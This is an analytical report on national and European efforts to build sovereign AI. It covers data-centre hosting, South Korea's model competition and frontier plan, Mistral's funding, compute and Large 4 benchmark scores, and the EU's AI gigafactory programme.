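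About half of all projects have a disclosed American partner, or four fifths of those that disclose any foreign partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Actual dependence on American technology is greater, because projects with no disclosed foreign partner, whose share rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, still need processors. CNAS finds it hard to imagine a sovereign data centre outside China that uses no American technology.

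About 40% of the model projects train from scratch, meaning the developer does all the training itself. All of these models are far behind the frontier, and about two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Most of the other projects adapt a foreign open-weight model to a national language or industry. Of the 25 that disclose their starting model, 14 used Meta's Llama. Some projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the Emirates now use Alibaba's Qwen.

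### Hosting a data centre and controlling it

CNAS counts an infrastructure project only if the chips are in the country or its region. That is a sensible rule for an index, but a government can host an enormous data centre and have no say over what anyone trains there. To control training, the government, or a company it can direct, must be able to reserve the chips for months and keep the finished weights.

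The United Arab Emirates has money and electricity, so it is a good test of whether these are enough. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that it has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It is planning a campus of up to 5 GW near Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building the first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The first 200 MW were almost finished in October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

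At the world average power use per H100 equivalent in January 2026, 200 megawatts would power about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Running at a third of their top speed for 90 days, those chips would do about 8 × 10^26 operations, more than Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4. So the Emirates will soon have enough compute within its borders for a frontier training run.

The Emirates' own models come from much smaller efforts. The country has produced the Falcon family of open-weight models, and in September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2-Think, a reasoning model. Consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* points out that they built K2-Think on Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is an awkward base for a country that, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for American chips.

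The Emirates depend on Washington for more than chip licences. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) argues that partner governments decide how to configure and govern the AI systems they deploy, while the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure those systems rely on stay American-made or under American control. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud, for example, keeps official data inside the emirate, but its more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips are in an Oracle cloud region.

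A host government has some leverage because nobody can move a data centre out of the country. But if it took over the chips, it would probably lose the next shipment, and it would still need people who could use the chips for a large training run. The Emirates seems to prefer buying stakes in American developers. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region are discussing a share of OpenAI's next financing round, which could raise $20–30 billion. A minority stake would give them part of any profits but not the model weights.

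Power is less of a problem, though the UAE would need much more of it. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, running at full load, would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do today, and the full campus would use a quarter of current national consumption. State companies are building a solar and battery plant and a gas plant, each meant to supply 1 GW around the clock. Security may be a harder problem. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March, and The National cites a Reuters report that the government is now splitting the 5 GW plan into smaller sites. Splitting the campus would make it harder to destroy but less suitable for large training runs.

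Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage of the same approach. Its state-backed company HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion on 2,200 megawatts of data centres, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They list American technology governance and the risk of not finishing as its main weaknesses. The national Arabic model, ALLaM, is adapted from Llama.

### South Korea's two programmes

South Korea has less money for AI than the Gulf states but a much larger AI industry. In June 2025 the government started a competition among Korean companies to build models from scratch. It wants the models to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's best systems, and it lets the teams that survive each round use state-owned chips.

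Motif 3, from the Korean start-up Motif Technologies, was the best model outside the United States and China in August 2026. It scored 47 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, while Claude Opus 5 led with 63. In January the best Korean model had scored 32 and GPT-5.2 had scored 51, according to the Korean news report *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* by 이. If the scale stayed the same, the leading score rose 12 points in seven months, and at that rate Motif 3 was roughly nine months behind.

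The government then eliminated Motif. Benchmarks made up only 40 of the 100 points in the evaluation, and officials said Motif's model had done less well on usability, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) and other Korean news reports. LG AI Research went through despite having the lowest benchmark scores of the four teams. These choices are reasonable if the government wants a model for Korean factories and ministries, but not if it wants to catch up with the leaders.

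The three remaining teams get about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026) reports that six months' rental would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. That is about $7 per chip-hour if each team has 1,000 chips and $20 if the three share them, so each team probably gets its own 1,000. A B200 does a little more than twice as much arithmetic as an H100. At a third of top speed, 1,000 B200s would do about 10^25 operations in six months, a tenth of California's threshold.

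The lag formula predicts that a Korean team with so little compute would be more than two years behind the owner of the largest data centre, but the measured gap is far smaller. Some teams have their own chips (SK Telecom bought those for its first model), and all of them can use published methods. The index may also overstate how good their models are, as user votes did for Kimi K3 before it was given harder tests. After complaints that teams had tuned their models to the benchmarks, Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

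LG has since improved its model. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) reports that in LG's own agent tests, K-EXAONE 2.5 slightly beat DeepSeek's lighter model, V4.1 Flash, on three of four but lost to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on three of four.

South Korean officials have concluded that the competition isn't enough. The vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that the gap had widened since Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The ministry therefore plans a separate frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data, and that participating companies must match the state's investment.

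The budget works out to about $290,000 per chip, far more than a chip costs. Either it also covers buildings, networking and years of electricity, or the number of chips isn't final. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the ministry has no specific plan yet for the chip money.

South Korean developers still buy their AI processors from Nvidia, because the country's memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, can't supply them. But the two companies give South Korea something to bargain with if the United States ever restricts those sales, and no Gulf state has anything comparable.

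### Japan, Canada and India

Japan is one of the two largest spenders in the CNAS index, so money isn't its main obstacle. consensusdrift lists it among the countries training from scratch with the frontier in mind, while Woodward and Rogoyski describe a selective fallback, in which Japan builds some domestic models and compute but still relies on global suppliers. Its results so far fit the selective fallback better, since in August only American, Chinese and Korean models scored above 40 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. SoftBank, one of Japan's largest technology investors, is helping to build Stargate UAE.

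Canada has an established developer, Cohere, but all four Korean models scored higher than the main Canadian ones in August. The Korean teams overtook the Canadian models within about a year of the competition's start, so experience alone doesn't keep a developer among the leaders. A 3.6 GW data-centre project would make Canada a major host of data centres, but Cohere would have to outbid American companies for the chips in it.

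India has 11 projects, more than any other country. It trains some models from scratch, including the government-backed BharatGen's, and supports Sarvam, whose models for Indian languages are used in health and education. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the strategy as a hybrid in which India controls its data and language models but relies on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for much of its cloud and on Nvidia and AMD for chips. Emirati money is funding one of its supercomputers. A general index is the right measure of who can reach the frontier, though it is a poor measure of a model meant for Indian-language clinics.

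| | Main strength | Domestic models | How developers built them | Artificial Analysis score, August 2026 (leader: 63) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | Industry, memory chips | Motif 3, K-EXAONE, A.X K2, Solar Open2 | From scratch | 47 |
| United Arab Emirates | Money, power | Falcon, K2-Think | Falcon from scratch, K2-Think from Qwen | 40 or lower |
| Saudi Arabia | Money, power | ALLaM | From Llama | 40 or lower |
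| Japan | Public money | Several state-backed models | Partly from scratch | 40 or lower |
| India | Many projects, local languages | Sarvam, Param2 | Partly from scratch | 40 or lower |
| Canada | An established developer | Cohere's models | From scratch | Below all four Korean models |

### Which of them could reach the frontier

Woodward and Rogoyski concluded in August that no state outside the United States and China was credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. Brookings (2026) considers it infeasible for almost any country to control every layer, from chips to applications. But a country can train a frontier model using foreign chips, as most of the leading Chinese developers do. Among these six countries, only South Korea has a plan that specifies a sum of money and a number of chips for training a frontier model. The ministry set out that plan after Woodward and Rogoyski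 wrote.

South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a parliamentary audit in October that his country was the only one after the United States and China able to develop frontier AI. He was defending his budget, but the scores support his ranking of the three countries. He also admitted that resources alone wouldn't produce a model like Mythos.

The chips would allow a serious attempt. Epoch AI forecasts that the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 will average about four H100e each. Rubin is stronger than that average, so 10,000 Rubin chips would be at least 40,000 H100e. In 90 days at a third of top speed, they would do about 10^26 operations, enough to cross California's threshold. But the programme starts only in March 2027, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (2026). If the cluster is running by the end of that year, and the compute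 of the largest data centre has kept doubling every seven months, that data centre will have about a hundred times as much compute as the cluster. The formula then gives a lag of about 20 months. Korean teams have so far done much better than the formula predicts, and using a higher figure for Rubin would shorten the lag by a few months, but neither makes first place likely. The ministry's stated aim of competing with the leading Chinese open models is more realistic.

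South Korea's largest shortfall is in money for later generations of models. In the audit, an opposition member described a company with 16 trillion won of capital, about 5 trillion of it public. The total is about $12 billion, roughly what Anthropic spends on training, research and internal use in one year. Without large sales, the programme would need a similar sum for the next model, and Korean developers have mostly released their weights for free. The government hasn't decided what form the company will take or how much of it the state will own. Parliament votes on the budget in December, and the ministry could choose a developer as early as February.

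## European developers and how far behind they are

On 6 October 2026, the French company Mistral released a preview of Large 4, which Artificial Analysis ranked as the best model from outside the United States and China, a place previously held by Motif 3. Apart from Google DeepMind, no other company in Europe trains general-purpose models at this level, so how far Europe is behind the frontier depends mostly on how far behind Mistral is.

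### Mistral's money

Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind in Paris, founded Mistral in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two researchers from Meta's Paris laboratory. The paper on Meta's first Llama model had 14 authors, including Lample and Lacroix. By May 2025 only three of the 14 were still at Meta and five had gone to Mistral, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Mistral raised €105 million about four weeks after it was founded.

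In September 2025 the Dutch lithography company ASML led a €1.7 billion round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). ASML invested €1.3 billion for an 11% stake. A year later Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* and Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised the company. The $31 billion in The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) is in Singapore dollars. The valuation is post-money, meaning that it includes the new €3 billion, so the investors in this round bought at most a seventh of the company. Samsung led the round, with the American firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, whose backers include the European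 Commission.

Mistral says its equity round, worth about $3.5 billion, is the largest that any European technology company has completed. That is roughly 4% of what Anthropic raised in its November share sale. The money would last about three and a half months at the rate Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

Mistral's revenue is harder to check. Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* reports that the company expects annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion this year. This measure usually scales current subscriptions and contracts up to a year, so a company can reach $1 billion after selling much less over the past twelve months. The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation* reports that Mensch now expects to beat the forecast but gave no new number. If he is right, Mistral earns about one eightieth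 as much as Anthropic. At a 50% margin, and if each model generation sells for one year, $1 billion of sales pays for a generation costing $500 million, and investors have to fund anything beyond that.

Most of Mistral's sales go to large companies. It counts more than 125 of them as customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, and manufacturing is its biggest market. It also signed an agreement with the French armed forces ministry in January.

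### Chips it has and chips it plans

Mistral has spent part of its money on data centres, borrowing $830 million for one near Paris and committing €1.2 billion to another in Sweden. It also rents compute from other companies, and since June 2025 it has sold compute through a service called Mistral Compute. Customers can use it to run Mistral's models or other developers' open-weight models.

Mistral's training clusters are small. It trained Large 3, its previous flagship, on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, as The Decoder reported in December 2025. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, by its own account (Gerke, *Large 4*). That is only about a quarter more chips, but each Blackwell does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H200. Measured in H100 equivalents, the cluster grew from about 3,000 to about 9,500 in ten months, a rate of roughly fourfold a year. SpaceXAI's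 Colossus 1 had ten times the computing power of the Large 4 cluster in September 2024.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* that Mistral wants to have six times as much compute within a year and intends to seek further funding. If its training cluster grew in proportion, it would reach about 57,000 H100e. A 90-day run at a third of the cluster's top speed would then use about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. That is over California's threshold, and the European Union would have its first frontier developer by the test that Schwab and colleagues use. But Mistral may well use much of the new capacity to serve customers.

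Mensch also told reporters that Mistral eventually wants to rely fully on capacity it builds itself, so the compute it owns "is going to grow ... around 100% in the next five years". He probably meant that Mistral will own close to 100% of the compute it uses. The Paypers took him to mean that owned compute will double, but a doubling over five years would make no sense alongside a sixfold rise in one year.

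Mistral's longer-term target is up to 1 GW of capacity in Europe by 2030. It wants several companies to commit to buying compute for years ahead, and it would build data centres on the basis of those commitments. This would address the problem ECFR identified, that banks won't lend for a data centre whose future income they can't estimate. Epoch AI put the cost of Huawei's 170-megawatt site at Horinger at $6.4 billion. At that price, a gigawatt would cost about $38 billion, about eleven times what Mistral raised in its last funding round, and would be less than 0.3% of the world capacity that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031.

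### Large 4

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only about 50 billion of them to produce each fragment of text. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a large model much cheaper to run. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch, kept training it for three weeks after the preview, and published the weights at the end of October. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that a compressed version takes up about 610 gigabytes and needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, which a hospital group or a ministry could buy.

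Mistral Large 4 has a stricter licence than Large 3. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) put Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use. Large 4 has a modified MIT licence. Customers can run the model, change it and build it into products, but they need an agreement with Mistral to sell access to it as a service. The change presumably keeps cloud companies from earning money on Large 4 without paying Mistral. Mistral's own service charges $0.70 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent and $2.10 per million received, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*.

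Artificial Analysis replaced its index three weeks after the preview, so scores need to be compared with care. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives results on version 4.3.2. For version 5, released on 28 October, the American and Chinese scores come from ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, and Mistral's from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Motif 3 scored 47 points in August on a version older than both, so its score can't be compared with any of these.

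| Model | Country | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5 | Cost per task, version 4.3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | – | 58 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | – | 46 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | – | 36 | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 46 | – | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 45 | 32 | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 44 | – | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | China | 42 | – | $0.25 |
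| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 39 | 32 | $0.27 |
| Large 4, preview | France | 38 | 25 | $1.13 |
| Large 4, final | France | – | 26 | – |

Version 5 puts 60% of its weight on tasks that are private or have hidden answers, which developers can't tune their models to. GLM-5.3 and the Large 4 preview each lost 13 points in the change to version 5. The final version of Large 4 scores less than half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. It is ten points below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and six points below the best open-weight models available at the end of October.

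Mistral's strongest results are in cyber security. The preview solved 82% of the tasks in one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, which Mistral advertises as the highest score of any model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1%, but Tom's Hardware notes that both declined some of the tasks, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is more skilled. On the hardest of the three tests in the same cyber index, Astra solved 37% of the tasks and Large 4 solved 16%. Refusals still matter to a bank testing its own defences. Lample told Journal du Net, in *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, that customers had reported sometimes having little or no access to closed models, so they couldn't use them to defend themselves.

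By Mistral's own figures, Large 4 also scores higher than Kimi K3 and far higher than Astra on a benchmark of legal work, and it beats Astra at locating objects in satellite images. Mistral's customers work in these fields, and it trained the model for them. A company with a small budget can do better by specializing than by competing in every field, but its scores in its chosen fields are a poor guide to how it compares overall.

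### About a year behind, and what the formula predicts

ECFR supports its estimate of a one-year lag by comparing Large 4 with GPT-5, which OpenAI released 14 months earlier. Mistral was once much closer. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* gives that model a score of 129, one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024, so the gap was about five months. By April 2026, when Mistral had Medium 3.5, the gap was 16 months. Most of the increase came after OpenAI introduced o1, the first model trained to reason at length. That training takes a great deal of compute, which may be why Mistral fell further behind then.

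The lag formula from the discussion of followers needs the ratio between the leader's compute and Mistral's. Mistral hasn't published the length of its run. If its 9,500 H100e ran for 90 days at a third of top speed, they did about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25. If American runs have grown fivefold a year in the 14 months since, they now take about 4.3 × 10^26 operations, or 18 times as many as Mistral's:

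lag = ln 18 ÷ ln 15 = 2.89 ÷ 2.71 = 1.07 years, or about 13 months

That is very close to the 14 months since GPT-5. Both the length of Mistral's run and Epoch's figure for GPT-5 are guesses, but the logarithm keeps the errors small:

| Assumption | Compute ratio | Predicted lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral's run lasted 180 days | 9 | 10 months |
| Mistral's run lasted 90 days | 18 | 13 months |
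| Mistral's run lasted 45 days | 36 | 16 months |
| Mistral's training cluster against all of Colossus 2 | About 120 | 21 months |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since no developer uses the world's largest data centre for a single year-long run. It is still relevant, because a company also needs chips for the experiments that come before a good run, and Mistral has few chips. So the formula and ECFR's estimate agree, with Mistral doing about as well as its compute allows or slightly better. One would also expect this of a developer that uses published methods and doesn't train on American models' outputs.

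A shortage of chips explains less of Mistral's gap with Chinese developers. Mistral executive Pierre Stock says that Large 4 took a third to a half as many chips as Chinese competitors use, according to Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4, il modello AI*. By the formula, that difference would put Mistral three to five months behind. Chinese models trail the American ones by four to eight months on most tests, so Mistral seems to be at least six months behind the Chinese ones. The difference in chips may be larger than Stock says. But GLM-5.3-Flash beat the Large 4 preview by four points with about a third as many parameters, which looks more like a difference in methods or data. Distillation would be one explanation.

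Mistral's sixfold plan won't narrow the gap much if the leaders keep growing fivefold a year. The ratio would fall from 18 to 15, and the lag would shrink by less than a month. If the leaders' compute grew only 2.6-fold, as the world's stock of AI chips did in the latest year, the lag would fall from 17 months to 12 under the formula. Mistral's chance of catching up depends at least as much on a slowdown in America as on its own expansion.

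### Narrower fields and new laboratories

Several European companies are each among the best in the world at one kind of AI. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes image generators, and its founders had worked on Stable Diffusion. In December 2025 it announced $300 million of new funding at a valuation of $3.25 billion. ElevenLabs, which two Polish founders built in London and New York, makes synthetic speech and raised $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion in February 2026. DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, raised $300 million at a valuation of $2 billion in 2024.

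None of these companies appears on a general index, but they can still lead in their own fields. A model that only makes pictures or voices takes far less compute to train than a frontier language model, so a few hundred million dollars can be enough. The danger is that general models keep taking over such tasks. Mistral, for example, advertises that Large 4 is fluent in more than 160 languages, and DeepL's business is translation. DeepL's chief executive, Jarek Kutylowski, is among those arguing that Europe needs its own general models.

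The newest European laboratories have raised more money and are trying different methods. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, started Advanced Machine Intelligence in Paris to build world models, which learn to predict how physical surroundings change. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build systems that learn from their own trial and error instead of human text. Each company raised about $1 billion in its first large round in 2026. That would pay for one month of Anthropic's research compute, so neither could win by training a bigger language model. Neither has yet shown that its method works at scale, but if either method does, Europe's position could change in a way that can't be predicted from compute.

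In June, the European Commission picked a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build the public sector's only entry, an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that will cover the EU's 24 official languages.

### Whose is Google DeepMind?

How far behind Europe is depends heavily on whether Google DeepMind counts as European. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 but kept the core of its research there. If we classify developers by where many of their researchers work, Europe had the world's best model in late 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch's index.

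Google owns and funds the company and supplies its chips. At the end of 2025 Google had about 5 million H100e, more than 500 times the cluster on which Mistral trained Large 4. Google, an American company, also owns the weights and decides where to train and run each model and whom to sell it to. American export law applies to Google as it does to Anthropic. If the Commerce Department sent Google a letter like the one of June 2026, which covered Anthropic's foreign employees, British researchers in London could lose access to a model they had helped to train, and the British government could not impose the same restriction on the Americans in Mountain View.

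DeepMind therefore counts as American in any comparison based on control, but it is the best evidence that people in Europe can build frontier models, given enough chips. DeepMind and other American-owned laboratories in Europe have also trained many of the researchers at their European competitors. Google, Meta and Microsoft opened laboratories in London, Paris and Zurich, where European researchers could work on the largest models without emigrating, and Mistral's founders came from two of them. American companies hire from these laboratories too. When Microsoft set up a new AI group in 2025 with an outpost in Zurich, its founding members included researchers from Google DeepMind.

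### People, start-ups and late-stage money

The technology investor Prosus and the data company Dealroom tried to measure where Europe falls short, and Segye Ilbo reports their 2026 figures. Europe has about 325,000 AI specialists, similar to the United States, and each region produces around 900 new venture-backed AI start-ups a year. Early investment in European start-ups is not far below the American level. Europe falls behind when companies need hundreds of millions to grow, and American investors lead 73% of the large late-stage rounds that European AI companies raise.

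Of the 15 companies that employ the most AI specialists in Europe, six are American technology giants and none is a European technology company.

These numbers support Mensch's claim that Europe has a "balance sheet problem" and no shortage of talent, but they don't prove it. The count of 325,000 specialists must include many people who apply AI in banks and car factories. Far fewer have kept a training run going on thousands of chips, and most of those learned to do it at an American company. Prosus also invests in European technology and would gain from more investment in it.

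Mistral is an exception to the 73%. A Dutch company led its 2025 round and a South Korean one led its 2026 round. Many of its shareholders are still American, including Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and, since September, funds run by BlackRock. A minority investor can't order Mistral to withdraw a model, so these stakes matter much less for control than Google's ownership of DeepMind. But Mistral needs another round for the sixfold plan, and that round will depend partly on American investors' willingness to invest.

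### Ecosia and the pressure from below

Mistral markets itself to Europeans as a supplier that neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off. Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, used Mistral's models but dropped them because they didn't meet its needs, the Romanian news site DCNews reports. Its chief executive said that moving to Chinese models had halved costs and improved overall performance. Ecosia switched to Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on servers in Europe, according to a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu.

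Ecosia runs downloaded copies of Chinese models on servers in Europe, so its users' data needn't go to China and no one there can turn the models off. This is awkward for Mistral, because Ecosia gets most of the protection Mistral offers while using a competitor's free models.

Ecosia is only one search engine, and it almost certainly judged a model older than Large 4. Huxiu places its switch shortly before an essay Mensch published on 15 October, when Mistral had not yet released Large 4's weights. This may matter because Large 4 closes some of the distance. On one test of working in a computer terminal, it scores 41%, a point above GLM-5.3. Not all Chinese models are cheap, either. At their strongest settings, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 cost nearly twice as much per task as the Large 4 preview. But Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored eight points higher than the preview at about a ninth of the cost.

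Asked whether firms should accept a worse or more expensive model for the sake of sovereignty, Mensch denied that there was any trade-off. He gave a better answer in September, saying that Chinese developers rarely deal directly with companies outside China, and that nobody knows when they will next publish an upgrade or whether Beijing will restrict exports. His customers want a promise that they will have better models in a year, and he thinks only a company that trains its own can make that promise. This argument should persuade Airbus, which plans decades ahead, but it is weaker for a search engine that can replace one set of weights with another in a few weeks.

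Mistral has also hedged by serving a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to its customers, according to Artificial Analysis. If Chinese open-weight models remain better and cheaper, Mistral could run a good business hosting them in Europe with its data centres, engineers and industrial clients. It could then pay for Large 5 only with money from investors who wanted Europe to have a model for reasons other than profit.

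## Europe's choice between building frontier models and using foreign ones

Governments are the investors most likely to want a European model for reasons other than profit. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Germany all have AI programmes, but most of their money is for data centres and start-ups. European politicians and company founders now publicly disagree about whether these programmes should also pay for a model as good as the American ones.

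### What the public programmes buy

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, its name for very large publicly supported AI data centres. It offers up to €10 billion of EU and national money and expects at least €20 billion from private investors. EuroHPC (the EU's supercomputing body) and 18 member states will use most of the public money to jointly buy computing time at the sites.

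Under the EU's plan for AI gigafactories, each of four smaller projects can get up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second, while each of three larger ones can get up to €200 million and then €800 million (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*). That adds up to €1 billion of EU money in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, and member states match it. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, objects that only about €1 billion is committed, which is probably the EU's share of the first phase. The rest probably depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget. A dispute between member states over competitiveness spending in that budget has held up the plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*.

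Bidding closed on 12 November. According to published accounts, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told reporters the next day that seven sites were planned. The accounts don't give the number of formal bids, but an earlier, informal call drew 77 proposals. The Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027, and each site must open within 18 months of signing its contract, so the first should be running in late 2028.

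The gigafactories are part of InvestAI, the Commission's €200 billion plan. Companies in the European AI Champions Initiative pledged €150 billion of that, according to Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* (2026), so at most a quarter is public money. The United Kingdom has set up a £500 million fund for AI start-ups, less than Anthropic spends in a month on compute for training, research and internal use.

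Germany has the most ambitious aim. In early November its government said it would help establish at least three European frontier laboratories by 2030, DCNews reports. Three laboratories with as much research compute as Anthropic has now would cost about $36 billion a year, more than the whole gigafactory programme, including private money. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, welcomed the plan but said that no country could do this alone.

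### The planned sites in chips

Press reports usually describe seven sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, writes that each would be about four times as powerful as the EU's present centres, which implies that the strongest of those has about 25,000 chips. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the tender requires a smaller project to match that centre in its first phase and have three times as many chips in its second, while a larger project must have at least four times as many. Only three of the seven sites therefore need 100,000 chips, and the other four need about 75,000, for a total of about 600,000.

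The leading American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 1.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e). If the European sites buy chips as powerful as the average Nvidia chip of 2026, each chip would count as about four H100e. By late 2028 the largest American site would have about 12 million H100e if its size kept doubling every seven months, or about 8 million if it grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI compute did in the latest year.

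| | Chips | H100e | Compared with Colossus 2 now | Compared with the largest US site in late 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One smaller site, first phase | 25,000 | 100,000 | 8% | About 1% |
| One larger site, second phase | 100,000 | 400,000 | 33% | 3–5% |
| All seven sites, second phase | 600,000 | 2.4 million | 200% | 20–30% |

Chips that European buyers order in 2027 will be more powerful than this year's average, which could double the percentages in the last column. But the second phase will probably finish after 2028, and the budget looks thin. €30 billion for 600,000 chips is €50,000 per chip, which must also cover buildings and power connections.

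Even so, one larger site could train a frontier model by California's definition. In 90 days, 400,000 H100e running at a third of their top speed would do about 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold and twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But a single developer would need the whole site for three months, and the Commission wants the sites to serve start-ups, established companies, universities and public authorities.

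The Commission's record suggests that it will divide up the gigafactories' compute. Its biggest compute award so far went to the Domyn consortium, for its open multilingual model. It is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year, according to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*. The same share of a larger gigafactory would be about 10,000 H100 equivalents, roughly what Mistral had when it trained Large 4.

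### What the leaders agreed in Dublin

The EU's heads of government held their first discussion dedicated to AI in Dublin on 13 November, with Mensch and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as guests. Von der Leyen said that technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion of investment. Report.az's *Costa* (2026) reports that this includes chip manufacturing, computing capacity and advanced models. Trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reports that the money is to come from private investors and the next EU budget, but she didn't say how much each would contribute.

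The leaders committed no new money. Von der Leyen promised a financing proposal, and the leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The officials who prepared the meeting had also asked how public purchasing could support European suppliers, the Greek technology site InfoCom reports. Such purchasing could matter a good deal to Mistral, whose revenue is far too small to pay for a frontier model.

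Five days later, 59 founders and scientists, including LeCun and the chief executives of DeepL and ElevenLabs, published an open letter asking for a dedicated AI budget. They warned that Europe would have to wait until 2035 for any money it didn't secure in the current negotiations. They did not specify an amount, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026).

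### The case for building

In his essay "Build or surrender", Mensch disputes the argument that Europe can leave frontier models to others and build applications on them, as it did with internet technology from elsewhere. He says the internet ran on open protocols that nobody owned, whereas the owner of a closed model decides its price, what customers may do with it and when to retire it. The owner can also cut off access, as Anthropic did in June on Washington's orders. In ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*, he predicts that Europe would get only second-tier export versions of foreign models.

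He also argues that AI would worsen Europe's trade balance. By his count, Europeans already pay American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. DeepL's Kutylowski gives the example of software companies that now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. Without European models, he told Politico, that money goes to the United States.

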